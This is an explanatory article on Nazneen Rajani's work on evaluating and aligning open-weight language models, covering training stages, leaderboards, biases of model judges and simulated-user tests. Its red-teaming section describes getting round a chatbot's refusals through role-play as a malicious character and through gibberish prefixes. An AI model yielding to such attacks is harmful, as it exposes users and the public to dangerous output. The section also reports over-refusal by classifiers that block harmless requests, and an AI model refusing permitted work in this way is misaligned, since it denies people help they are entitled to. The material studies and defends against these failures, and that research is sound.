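# Nazneen Rajani's views on evaluating and aligning open-weight language models

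## Who Nazneen Rajani is and how an open chatbot is built

Nazneen Rajani is a computer scientist who works on the evaluation and alignment of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Alignment means training a model to behave as its makers and users intend. In 2023 she was a research lead at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and publishes machine-learning models, and she now runs a start-up called Collinear AI. Much of her work concerns open-weight models, which are language models that anyone can download in the form of their trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds.

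Most of what she has said about these models dates from 2023, and it covers four main positions. She thinks public benchmarks mostly measure what a model has learnt before anyone turns it into a chatbot, and that the language models now used in place of human judges have their own biases. She wants developers to build and share a data set for red-teaming, which means testing a model with prompts written to bring out harmful behaviour. She considers data that people write or rate valuable, but slow and expensive to collect. She also thinks open models tuned on text from stronger models can be as good to chat with as ChatGPT was in 2023.

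### Career

Rajani took her doctorate in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, where she worked with Ray Mooney on problems in language and vision. She also worked on explainable AI, which covers methods for showing why a model gave a particular answer. She devised visual explanations for ensembles, which are systems that pool several models, and then proposed two measures of how good an explanation is. Neither measure requires people to write reference answers. These details come from the biography that Rajani (2023) supplied for *Taming the Wild West of LLMs*, her keynote at The AI Conference that year. She was therefore interested in evaluation without human labels before chatbots made the problem expensive.

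At Salesforce Research she studied commonsense reasoning and interpretability, and led a small team that tried to make text-generating systems robust, so that they keep working when the input is unlike their training data. She then joined Hugging Face's H4 team, short for helpful, harmless, honest and huggy, which set out to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. While there she said she was preoccupied with how to test for abilities that emerge as models grow, and with the trade-off between safety and usefulness, since a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. She wanted to measure this trade-off and find the "pareto front", the set of models that cannot improve on one quality without getting worse on the other.

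Two official lists name Rajani as a member of the United Nations' advisory body on AI. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (26 October 2023) lists her among 39 people as "Lead Researcher at Hugging Face". A later list with biographies, *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, gives her role as founder and chief executive of Collinear AI. The body is distinct from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025 after the advisory body had recommended such a panel, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

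### From text predictor to chatbot

Rajani lists four stages in the training of a large language model in the slides for her keynote, *Taming the Wild West of LLMs*. A few weeks later, she presented the same list in *Recipe for Training Helpful Chatbots*, a guest lecture for Stanford's CS25, but called them four "ways of learning". That is a better name, since one of the four does not change the model.

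A developer first pretrains the model by having it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) throughout a very large body of text, adjusting the parameters to improve the predictions. This produces a foundation model such as GPT-3, BLOOM or LLaMA. It continues text fluently, but it has not been trained specifically to answer questions, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. H4 skipped pretraining, which is by far the most expensive stage. It planned to take a pretrained model that someone else had released and, in Rajani's words, "recreate the secret sauce of alignment on it".

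With in-context learning, the user puts an instruction or a few worked examples before the request, and the model continues the pattern. Rajani gives the example of showing GPT-3 a poem, after which it will write another on a different topic. The model's parameters don't change, so the effect ends with the prompt. She mentions one variant that does change the parameters, context distillation, in which developers train the model to behave as though a given prompt were always present.

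Supervised fine-tuning is further training on examples of good answers to instructions. Each record holds an instruction, sometimes an input (such as a passage to summarise), and the output the model should produce. Other language models can write these records, but H4 began by paying people to write 10,000 pairs of instructions and answers. It copied the mix of tasks that OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose paper set out the recipe that most chatbot builders then followed. Open-ended generation made up the largest share. One of OpenAI's categories was labelled only "other", and since nobody outside the company knew what was in it, H4 filled it with questions about computer code. This stage produces a model that follows instructions and is, as Rajani puts it, "chatty".

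The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People write only the prompts. The model produces two answers to each, and a person, usually called an annotator, records which is better and by how much. In one of H4's dialogues, the annotator asked for a text message wishing a husband a happy anniversary, then complained that the draft left out the eight years of marriage. The model offered two revisions, and the annotator chose one by a margin of 1 on a scale of 1 to 4, meaning it was only slightly better. Developers use these records, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the reward model.

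The chatbot gets only one score for all the word choices in a complete answer, so it needs many examples to learn from. Rajani estimated that the whole InstructGPT process used about 100,000. New data also has to be collected as the model changes. H4 gave its data vendor access to the current version, and the vendor's annotators spent a week talking to it and ranking its answers. H4 then retrained the model on the results and sent back an improved version.

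Newspaper accounts tend to treat the last two stages as one. The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* (2023), which Rajani cites in both talks, describes how OpenAI hired hundreds of people who showed an early ChatGPT how to respond to particular questions, rated its responses and corrected its mistakes. The newspaper calls all of this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On Rajani's list, the demonstrations are supervised fine-tuning, and only the ratings belong to RLHF. The article also compares ChatGPT with Galactica, a chatbot that Meta had released two weeks earlier and withdrew after complaints that it made up historical events. Both used the same basic technology, and The New York Times attributes their different outcomes to human feedback, but the two products may have differed in other ways.

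Rajani separates the stages by their purpose. In the Stanford CS25 lecture, she said that supervised fine-tuning makes a model helpful, and that the reward model and reinforcement learning are the guardrails that make it harmless. She also gives each stage its own test: whether the model follows instructions, whether the reward model ranks answers correctly, and whether the finished chatbot withstands red-teaming. OpenAI had told its annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness when the three conflicted. H4 put helpfulness first because its early models were too weak to be worth asking for anything else. "We weren't even focusing on harmlessness," she told the students. So by her own account, the preference data that H4 bought in 2023 mostly didn't serve harmlessness, the purpose she assigns to that stage.

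### Open, limited and closed access

In the keynote, Rajani sorts models by how much of them outsiders can access. The makers of an open-access model publish its source code, parameters and training data, including where the data came from, in what proportions, and how they cleaned and selected it. They also publish a paper or blog post on the model's design, its test results, and any safety filters or human feedback they added afterwards. The makers of a closed-access model publish only a paper or blog post, which may give just an overview. Limited access falls between the two. People can use the model through a programming interface or by answering a call for research proposals, but they don't get a copy.

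She lists four reasons for open access: other researchers can reproduce the results and replicate parts of the model, audit it and analyse its risks, use it as an object of research, and better interpret what it produces. Her three reasons for closed access are safety concerns, competitive advantage, and the expense of setting up guardrails for safe access. She gives these reasons as bullet points, without arguing for them or indicating how much weight each carries. The expense presumably arises because a company that lets the public use its model has to filter requests and watch for abuse, whereas a company that releases only a paper does not. Her first takeaway at the end of the talk was that "open source ML has huge potential impact", which leaves little doubt that her sympathies are with open models. Still, the programme entry listed the pros and cons of both kinds of model as a topic,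 and she does not call for closed models to be opened anywhere in the slides.

Open access in this sense requires more than open weights. Meta let people download the parameters of Llama 2 but kept back the training data. The French company Mistral did the same with the model on which H4 built Zephyr, its best-known chatbot. Both are open-weight models, but neither meets Rajani's definition of open access. In the lecture she still called Mistral's model "open source", as most people did. BLOOM, a multilingual model from a large volunteer collaboration in which she took part, comes much closer to her definition.

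The gap weakens her list of advantages when applied to the models most people now call open. Someone who has only the parameters can run the model, red-team it, examine its internal workings and train it further, but they cannot reproduce the original training or search the training text for private information or benchmark answers. An audit of an open-weight model can therefore test its behaviour but largely cannot trace the causes. Anyone who has the parameters can also train away the model's refusals, which may be part of what Rajani meant by "safety concerns". She seems to have been aware that the data was missing. She names four pivotal moments for open models. The first is Meta's LLaMA releases, and the other three are projects known chiefly for data. Together's RedPajama and the Allen Institute's Dolma are collections of pretraining text, and Open Assistant is a set of conversations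 that volunteers wrote and rated.

### What the record consists of

Almost all the statements that are Rajani's alone date from the autumn of 2023. They come from the keynote, its programme entry and the Stanford lecture, including her answers to students' questions. She told the students that the UN had announced its advisory body "last week", so the lecture took place around the start of November. It is the fullest source for all four positions, but it survives as a machine transcript that garbles names. The data vendor transcribed as "search" and "SERT" is probably Surge AI. In much of the lecture Rajani describes what "we" did, so the results are H4's even where the commentary is hers.

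The second group consists of texts she wrote with others. Her Hugging Face profile lists sixteen papers, including those on BLOOM and Zephyr. The newest is the Zephyr paper, from October 2023. H4's blog posts from that year, including one on red-teaming and one comparing GPT-4 with human raters, are also joint work. She put her name to all of these texts, but it is seldom possible to tell whether a given idea was hers or a colleague's. The record of her social media posts, under the handle @nazneenrajani, is too thin to establish any view that isn't already in the talks and papers, or to show whether she has changed her mind since.

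From 2024 on, most of the material comes from or through her company, Collinear. Together AI, a cloud provider, published *Dynamic AI agent testing for the real world* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) to promote a Collinear product alongside one of its own. Rajani is the third of the post's five authors. *Collinear streamlines model customization using Amazon SageMaker AI*, a customer story from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, quotes her co-founder Soumyadeep Bakshi but not her. Texts like these are good evidence of what Collinear sells but weak evidence of what Rajani thinks.

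Rajani founded Collinear in 2023, the same year as the talks, according to *Collinear AI*, a profile on the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle. The company's early pitch, still on its Wellfound recruitment profile, *Collinear.ai*, was "customization-as-a-service", which meant adapting open models to a business's needs, partly with synthetic data, to speed up their adoption. By late 2026 the company had switched to selling simulated workplaces where AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, can practise and be tested before deployment. Language models such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek play the colleagues and customers. AWS reports that Collinear works with three of the world's top four AI laboratories, so its customers now include developers of the closed models it once offered an alternative to.

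Rajani has therefore had a commercial interest in her subject throughout, but that interest has changed. In 2023 she worked for a company that hosts open models, and she was founding or about to found Collinear, whose customers would have to believe that such models could be aligned well and cheaply. Today Collinear gains when customers conclude that ordinary benchmarks are inadequate. In its post with Together AI, the company argues that most evaluations assume a clear, polite and consistent user, and it offers software that simulates users who are impatient or confused. A language model then grades the agent's replies, a practice whose biases Rajani had catalogued two years before. In the company's cybersecurity benchmark, CWE-bench, an agent has to repair a flaw in real software, and a program rather than a model checks the repair, according to Simplify's *Collinear AI*, a third recruitment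 profile.

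## What benchmarks, leaderboards and model judges can measure

At the end of her 2023 keynote, Rajani described a "benchmarking gap", saying that developers lacked good tests of what RLHF had done to a model and of how easily users could make it misbehave. MMLU, one of the best-known public benchmarks of the time, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, so it mostly tests what a model learned in pretraining.

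Figures from that summer support her. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 conversations. The model's MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3, but its score for open-ended conversation rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. The larger LLaMA-13B, without that training, scored 47.0 on MMLU and only 2.61 for conversation. Anyone choosing between the two by MMLU would have picked the one that scored lower for conversation. However, GPT-4 gave the conversation scores, and Rajani had doubts about it as a judge.

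### Three tests for a chatbot

The keynote gives details of the three tests that Rajani matches to the stages of training. For instruction following, the tester looks for useful, on-topic answers, even to open-ended requests such as her example of a list of New Year's resolutions. The reward model should score truthful answers above untruthful ones and more helpful answers above less helpful ones. For red-teaming, she suggests prompts such as "How do I plan a bank robbery?"

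Her slides show how uneven the available tools were. They list five leaderboards and benchmarks for instruction following, but have only one slide on benchmarking reward models and, for red-teaming, a link to her own team's blog post. Nathan Lambert, a colleague on H4, later led work on RewardBench, which tests reward models on pairs of answers, one of them marked as better. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) used 2,981 such pairs. But outsiders can seldom test the reward model behind a chatbot, because companies rarely publish it. The test is also indirect, because RLHF pushes a chatbot towards answers the reward model overrates, and a fixed set of pairs may contain none of them.

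### Leaderboards and Elo ratings

Most of the leaderboards in the keynote came from LMSYS, the research group behind the Vicuna chatbot. On its Chatbot Arena, a visitor asks two anonymous models a question and votes for the better answer before learning which models they were. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) ranked models on 42,000 of these votes. It also listed scores from MMLU and from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades. Hugging Face's leaderboard used paid raters and a fixed, unpublished set of prompts. This gives more control than the Arena over what raters see, but fewer votes and a narrower range of requests.

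Both leaderboards turned votes into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If model A has rating a and model B has rating b, the expected chance that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

In Hugging Face's study, human raters gave Vicuna a rating of 1140 and Dolly 802. With that 338-point difference, Vicuna should win 1/(1 + 10^(−338/400)), or about 87.5%, of the time. After each comparison, the winner gains points and the loser loses the same number, with more points changing hands when the result is unexpected.

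Only the differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. A rating of 1140 describes how a model compares with the models it competed against, and if those were all poor, the leader might be poor too. An Elo rating also can't show why people preferred an answer. A model could get the same rating by being accurate or by being long and agreeable.

### GPT-4 against human raters

Rajani was first author of Hugging Face's *Can foundation models label data like humans?*, published in June 2023 with six co-authors. Developers had begun to announce that people preferred their models to ChatGPT, when the preferences came from GPT-4's judgments. The team wanted to know whether GPT-4's judgments could safely replace those of people.

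They collected 327 prompts written by people, 25 of them about code, and ran them through four open models of 12 to 13 billion parameters: Vicuna, Koala, OpenAssistant and Dolly. Raters from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, compared the answers in pairs for helpfulness and truthfulness. A rating of 1 meant that the first answer was much better, 8 that the second was, and 4 or 5 that there was little between them. GPT-4 then rated pairs on the same scale. In further runs the team added answers written by trained people, told GPT-4 to correct its bias, or asked it to score each answer separately. These are the median Elo ratings, without counting ties:

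| Source of answers | Human raters | GPT-4 | GPT-4, human answers added | GPT-4 told to correct its bias | GPT-4 scoring each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 1140 | 1134 | 1148 | 1066 | 1136 |
| Koala | 1073 | 1082 | 1097 | 1105 | 1081 |
| OpenAssistant | 986 | 972 | 985 | 1075 | 961 |
| People | – | – | 940 | 916 | 958 |
| Dolly | 802 | 812 | 824 | 835 | 862 |

GPT-4 ranked the four models in the same order as the human raters, with similar gaps between them. The order stayed the same when the team counted ratings of 4 and 5 as ties: the scores were 1130, 1061, 988 and 820 from people, and 1114, 1082, 973 and 831 from GPT-4. On this evidence, GPT-4 looks like a good replacement for human raters.

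GPT-4's individual ratings agree much less well with people's. The correlation was 0.60 for brainstorming, 0.55 for creative writing, 0.46 for commonsense reasoning, 0.44 for answering questions, 0.40 for summarising and 0.33 for code. The team's explanation was that people are better at spotting factual mistakes, which matter more in code than in brainstorming. A leaderboard can still rank models accurately, since errors on single prompts partly cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. This averaging helps less with preference data, because a reward model learns from the individual labels. So GPT-4 could rank these four models much as people did and still be a poor substitute for people in labelling data.

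GPT-4 also favoured whichever answer came first, and returned a rating of 1 far too often. The team had randomised the order, so the bias added noise to the ratings without helping any particular model. To correct this, the team told GPT-4 that models like it were "extremely prone to positional bias". The bias then flipped towards the second answer, though less strongly, and GPT-4 sometimes returned a 0, which isn't on the scale. Vicuna fell from first place to third, then returned to first when the team counted ties. Asking for a separate score for each answer worked much better.

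Surprisingly, the human-written answers ranked below those of three of the four chatbots. The authors suspected "unintentional doping": GPT-4 might favour models trained on text from ChatGPT and related models, because their style resembles its own. Rajani repeated this explanation in her keynote. It fits Vicuna and Koala, which were trained on ChatGPT conversations, but not OpenAssistant, which also beat the human answers but whose training conversations came from volunteers.

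Length is probably a large part of the explanation. Half of the human answers had 42 tokens or fewer. When asked for the genre of *Love in the Time of Cholera*, a person wrote "Fiction", while Koala wrote a paragraph that mistakenly described the novel's heroine as one of two men in love with her. GPT-4 called Koala's answer "more detailed and accurate" and gave it the highest possible preference. But the study reports no human ratings of the human-written answers, and people might also have found "Fiction" too short.

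Four models of similar size are a small sample, and most of their ratings are too close to separate. In the human ratings, Vicuna's interval (1061 to 1219) overlaps with Koala's (999 to 1147), which overlaps with OpenAssistant's. Only Dolly's interval (730 to 878) overlaps with none of the others, so the only firm result is that Dolly came last. The correlation for code is based on 25 prompts. GPT-4 also had to give its rating before its explanation, which may have prevented it from reasoning toward a better rating. It was the only model judge, and newer models have long since replaced it.

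### The case for model judges

Rajani cited Zheng and colleagues for the weaknesses of GPT-4 as a judge, but they mainly argue for using it. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers to MT-Bench questions. GPT-4 agreed with these experts 85% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with one another (81%). If people differ that much, a model can't reasonably be expected to match all of them.

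The 85% figure leaves out over a third of the votes: ties, including cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. With those votes included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with one another 63% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also compared models of very different quality, from untuned LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 itself. Agreement rose from 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for the most uneven ones, so GPT-4 was reliable when one answer was clearly better but much less so when the difference was small. Hugging Face's four models were closer in quality, and its correlations counted all degrees of preference, which makes the two studies easier to reconcile than their headline numbers suggest.

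Zheng and colleagues found the same biases. When judging two very similar answers from the same model, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the answers swapped places only 65% of the time, and an early version of Claude only 24%. When the researchers padded answers by repeating a list in other words, GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 2 of 23 cases and the other judges in 21. The researchers could not determine whether judges favour their own writing. GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 when it first worked out its own answer to use as a reference.

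Their remedy for position bias was to ask the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and count a win only if the verdict stayed the same. This doubles the number of queries but doesn't rely on the judge to correct itself, as Hugging Face's unsuccessful instruction did.

### Do newer judges have the same biases?

The best model judges have largely lost their bias towards answers in one position. In spring 2026 Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. They measured position bias as the distance from an even split between first and second answers, so 0 is no bias and 0.5 is the maximum. On MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125 and the small open-weight Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 despite being a recent model. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly identical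 verdicts when asked again, so consistent verdicts don't show that a judge is unbiased. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models under 32 billion parameters were generally the most affected, and that larger models and longer reasoning did much better.

A model's position bias can also change from one test to another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. On the text summaries used in *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model mostly favoured the second. So did Claude Haiku 4.5, in 794 of the 908 cases where order affected its verdict, although Norman and colleagues had found little bias in it on MT-Bench. Developers therefore can't look up a judge's bias once and subtract it, and still need to swap the order of the answers.

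The evidence on length bias conflicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found them more vulnerable to padding than to position. Its padding test is more direct, because it lengthens an answer without changing its meaning, but it covers a different kind of judge. The paper also found that these judges favoured their own answers.

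Rajani's point about creative and factual tasks has held up worst. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Claude Opus 4.6 picked it 96% of the time, against 67% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, the two models scored almost the same, at 85% and 83%. The best judges are now strong at identifying correct answers but have hardly improved at predicting human preferences, perhaps because people's disagreement with one another limits how well any judge can score.

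Norman and colleagues consider even 85% flattering, and prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge on MT-Bench, agrees with humans 84.9% of the time, but its kappa is 0.51. Correcting for chance doesn't seem to explain the whole drop, since 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70 if judge and human each chose the first answer half the time. The rest of the drop probably comes from ties, which the raw figure omits.

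### Broken but fixable

The wider debate about benchmarks has moved on from whether they measure conversation. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says that models have saturated the familiar kind of test, which is text-only, easy to grade and short enough for an expert to finish in hours. Its example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. New tests will have to give up one of those features, or the assumption that human experts do better than models.

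The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable", as Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarizes his view. The basic method is to train models on one set of data, rank them on another and let developers compete. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in its description of Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, credits this method with real progress but says it is now in crisis. One old objection is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure gets worse once people compete on it.

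Gasser and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, are less hopeful about repairs, because they think better tests can reduce gaming but never end it. They conclude that overseers need ways to notice when a test has stopped working. Nick Heiner of the data company Surge AI gives current examples in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (2026), including models that have memorised a public set of coding problems. He recommends better expert data, which Surge AI sells. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, comes closest to Rajani's original complaint. He writes that developers know how to raise a score but are much less clear about how to build a benchmark worth scoring well on.

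Much of this dispute depends on what people use a score for. In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo distinguishes the two main uses: guiding research and certifying that a system is ready for a particular job. A benchmark can be good for the first without being good for the second. MMLU, for example, was a fair guide for pretraining but never established that a chatbot could deal with an angry customer.

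### Testing agents on simulated users

Rajani's later work is about angry customers, among others. She is the last of six authors on the first version of *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), and the last of five on the version that appeared at a major computational linguistics conference in July 2026. All five give Collinear as their affiliation on the later version.

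The paper starts from τ-Bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests by looking things up and making changes in a database, while another language model plays the customer. That customer is normally cooperative. Telling the model to be impatient works poorly, because the impatience fades as the conversation goes on. Collinear's method, TraitBasis, changes the model's internal activations instead, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The researchers take four pairs of responses that differ only in how impatient the customer sounds, average the activations for each response, and subtract the calm one from the impatient one. The average difference is a direction, v, that stands for impatience. While the model plays the customer, they add a multiple of it to each activation h:

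h → h + αv

Increasing α makes the simulated customer more impatient. The same method also varies the customer's confusion, scepticism and incoherence. Outside testers can use this method only with an open-weight model, and here Llama 3.1 8B simulated the customer.

Human annotators found these customers more realistic than the alternatives. TraitBasis had an Elo rating of 1624, against 1561 for a model fine-tuned on 13,000 examples and 1530 for prompting. With a 63-point lead, annotators should prefer TraitBasis to the fine-tuned model about 59% of the time, a modest advantage. The difference was larger over long conversations. The trait faded in 94% of prompted conversations and 66% of fine-tuned ones, but mostly held steady or grew with TraitBasis.

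He and colleagues then measured how much the agents' success rates changed when the customer became difficult. These are averages over the four traits, in per cent:

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom and telehealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | −13.2 | −2.1 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −28.1 | −12.8 |
| Kimi K2 | −8.7 | −30.0 | −12.2 |
| GPT-5 | −20.4 | −39.6 | −19.9 |

The largest fall was 62.6%, for GPT-5 with impatient retail customers. The paper's summary understates this, giving an average fall of 4–20% (2–30% in the 2025 version). The conclusion still puts the largest fall at 46%, Kimi K2's result with confused retail customers. GPT-5 was probably added late. The telecom and telehealth figures come from only 35 tasks, each run three times, so small differences there mean little.

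An outside test, *ECom-Bench* (2025), supports the general finding. GPT-4o completed 58.3% of online-shopping tasks when the customer was calm, patient and clear, and 40.0% when the customer was angry, impatient and vague. Anger alone lowered the completion rate by about 3 points and vagueness alone by about 13, so much of the drop may come from missing information rather than anger. The researchers chose 20 tasks they knew were sensitive to the customer's manner, which exaggerates the effect.

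The Collinear paper also describes a failure by a model judge. The team gave each simulated customer two traits and asked annotators to name them. People named both correctly in 62.5% of TraitBasis conversations and 37.9% of prompted ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 21.7% and 70.4%. The team thinks Claude was matching keywords, since prompted customers tend to announce that they are impatient, and treated the human answers as correct. That choice favours the team's own product, but it is also consistent with Rajani's 2023 study.

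It is still uncertain whether agents would fail in the same way with real customers. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) ran 2,000 simulated conversations and then repeated the set-up with people. The simulations reproduced personality types fairly well but may have missed how strongly people react to the way an AI behaves. In *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), a model that stayed in character in conversation often broke character in its other actions, and Collinear's annotators judged realism from conversations alone. Checking a simulator automatically is also hard. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered simulated users in ten ways and tested whether a purpose-built score rated the unaltered conversation higher. It did so between 48% and 71% of the time, depending on the alteration, where guessing would give 50%.

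## Why she wants red-teaming data to be shared

Rajani argued for sharing red-teaming data in "Red-Teaming Large Language Models", a 2023 Hugging Face post she wrote with Nathan Lambert and Lewis Tunstall. A Chinese translation, innovation64's *Upload red-teaming-cn.md*, names all three in its header. *OpenAI, Hugging Face and DEFCON 31 (August 2023) on Red Teaming ChatGPT*, an article on the security site OODA Loop, reproduces the English text.

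The post compares red-teaming with an older kind of test, the adversarial attack. Both are meant to make a model produce something its makers don't want. An adversarial attack can be gibberish, such as the string "aaabbbcc" placed before every prompt. Red-teaming prompts use ordinary language, so they are closer to what a real user might type. They also take imagination, because if developers have trained a model to refuse harmful requests, testers may have to invent a situation that gets round the refusal, for example by asking it to play a malicious character.

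Red-teaming takes a lot of work mainly because there are so many possible prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens. Nearly all are nonsense, but nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of the rest. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, 20 of whom described the work as a search through this space.

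### The argument for sharing

Rajani and her co-authors argue that developers don't know all of a model's abilities in advance, because some emerge as models grow, without anyone training for them. Developers therefore have to test for dangerous abilities by simulating situations in which a model could use them. The post's examples include a model that seeks resources, persuades people to harm themselves, or orders chemicals online. The authors write that "our model's safety behavior is tied to the strength of our red-teaming ...", so a model that passes weak tests may still be dangerous.

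Thorough red-teaming takes more people and computing power than a small developer is likely to have. Rajani and her co-authors want companies, universities and governments to share datasets and good practice so that small developers can also red-team their models before release.

The first part is sound, but the claim that the only way to know a model's abilities is to simulate "all possible scenarios" goes too far. Nobody can simulate them all, and sharing doesn't solve the problem, because developers who all run the same tests miss the same failures.

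The claim about cost is plausible, but there are few figures to support it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises and found that none had published its full cost. One of them, Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), gives enough detail for a rough estimate. Anthropic paid most of its testers $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. At that rate, its 38,961 attacks would have cost about $58,000 to $74,000, before staff time and computing. A volunteer project might not be able to raise that much, though a large laboratory could easily afford it.

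### Helpful or evasive

Developers could avoid much of this work by having the model refuse anything that looks risky. The post describes using a classifier, a second model that checks each prompt for topics that could lead to offensive text. When the classifier finds one, the chatbot gives a canned reply. The authors thought this would be too restrictive because the chatbot would often evade reasonable requests.

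Even when a classifier flags few harmless prompts, most of the canned replies it triggers can be to harmless prompts. Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and that the classifier catches every harmful prompt but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Users would then get about ten canned replies to harmless prompts for every one to a harmful prompt. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which a real model made this kind of mistake, refusing to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

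A dataset of only attacks can't reveal this problem, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Developers also need harmless prompts that look dangerous. The authors left this trade-off for future work, and the three open datasets they recommended all deal with harmful output.

### The three datasets

The first, Meta's Bot Adversarial Dialogues, contains about 5,000 conversations in which paid workers tried to make chatbots say offensive things. RealToxicityPrompts, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 100,000 pieces of web text for a model to continue. It's an odd choice for a list of red-teaming data, because nobody wrote the text to attack a chatbot.

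The third is Anthropic's set of 38,961 attacks. Ganguli and colleagues asked 324 American crowdworkers to make a chatbot behave badly in open-ended conversation. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers tested models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, each in four versions:

- a plain language model
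- a model with a long prompt showing it how to be helpful, honest and harmless
- a model that wrote 16 replies, of which the worker saw only the two least harmful
- a model trained with RLHF.

The main finding was that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other versions did not. The 16-reply version was the hardest to attack at any size, though it tended to be harmless by being evasive. The RLHF result is weaker than it sounds because it depends on harmlessness scores from the same kind of reward model used in the RLHF, and the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

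The dataset also has gaps. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some of them reused a template, changing only a word or two. Reviewers often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.32. Anthropic's own staff found successful role-play attacks that are missing from the data. The dataset also has no attacks involving code, although the models had learnt some Python. Rajani and her co-authors noted that no open dataset covered code, and called for ways to test more serious dangers, such as a model acting in the physical world.

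### What a good score proves

Once attacks are public, developers can train their models to resist them. The post treats this as a normal use of red-teaming results, and Anthropic trained its reward model on its own attacks. But a developer who has trained a model on a set of attacks can no longer test the model fairly with them. Publishing a fixed set of attacks turns red-teaming into another benchmark. NVIDIA distinguishes the two because red-teamers look for new failures rather than repeatable results.

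Anthropic's study shows why that matters. The company had earlier found that the helpful, honest and harmless prompt made models less toxic in tests with fixed prompts, but in the new study it made no discernible difference against live attackers. Ganguli and colleagues thought the fixed prompts, taken from RealToxicityPrompts, might have been less adversarial.

Public attacks are still useful as a minimum standard. A model that fails well-known attacks isn't ready for release, even if passing them proves little. Developers can also share methods for producing new attacks, and these methods probably go out of date more slowly than the attacks themselves. The post called for sharing both attacks and methods. One example of such sharing is NVIDIA's open-source toolkit garak, which has tests for more than 120 categories of vulnerability.

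### Could sharing help attackers?

Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that someone could use their data to train a more harmful model or find weaknesses in existing products. After consulting academics and representatives of three companies, they decided that publishing the data would do more good than harm, though they were uneasy about making that decision largely by themselves. When Anthropic later tested for national security risks, it withheld the details.

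That seems a reasonable place to draw the line, but it complicates Rajani's argument. The dangers that most urgently need testing are also the ones for which publishing successful attacks is riskiest. Organisations could share those attacks privately, as the post's "structured process for sharing information" allows, but someone would then have to decide which small developers to trust.

### "Security theater"

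Feffer and colleagues reviewed the six exercises and 104 research papers, and found no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it or what testers should report. They conclude that treating it as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. None of the six exercises led a company to withhold its model. Practice may have changed since, at least at NVIDIA, which calls human red-teaming a critical part of its decisions about releasing models.

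There is still a case for sharing. All six exercises exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, and Feffer and colleagues think secrecy makes the results less useful. Only three of the exercises published examples of their findings, and only Anthropic released a full dataset. Feffer and colleagues also want testers to disclose their costs and the risks they knowingly left untested, which might teach a small developer more than another list of prompts would.

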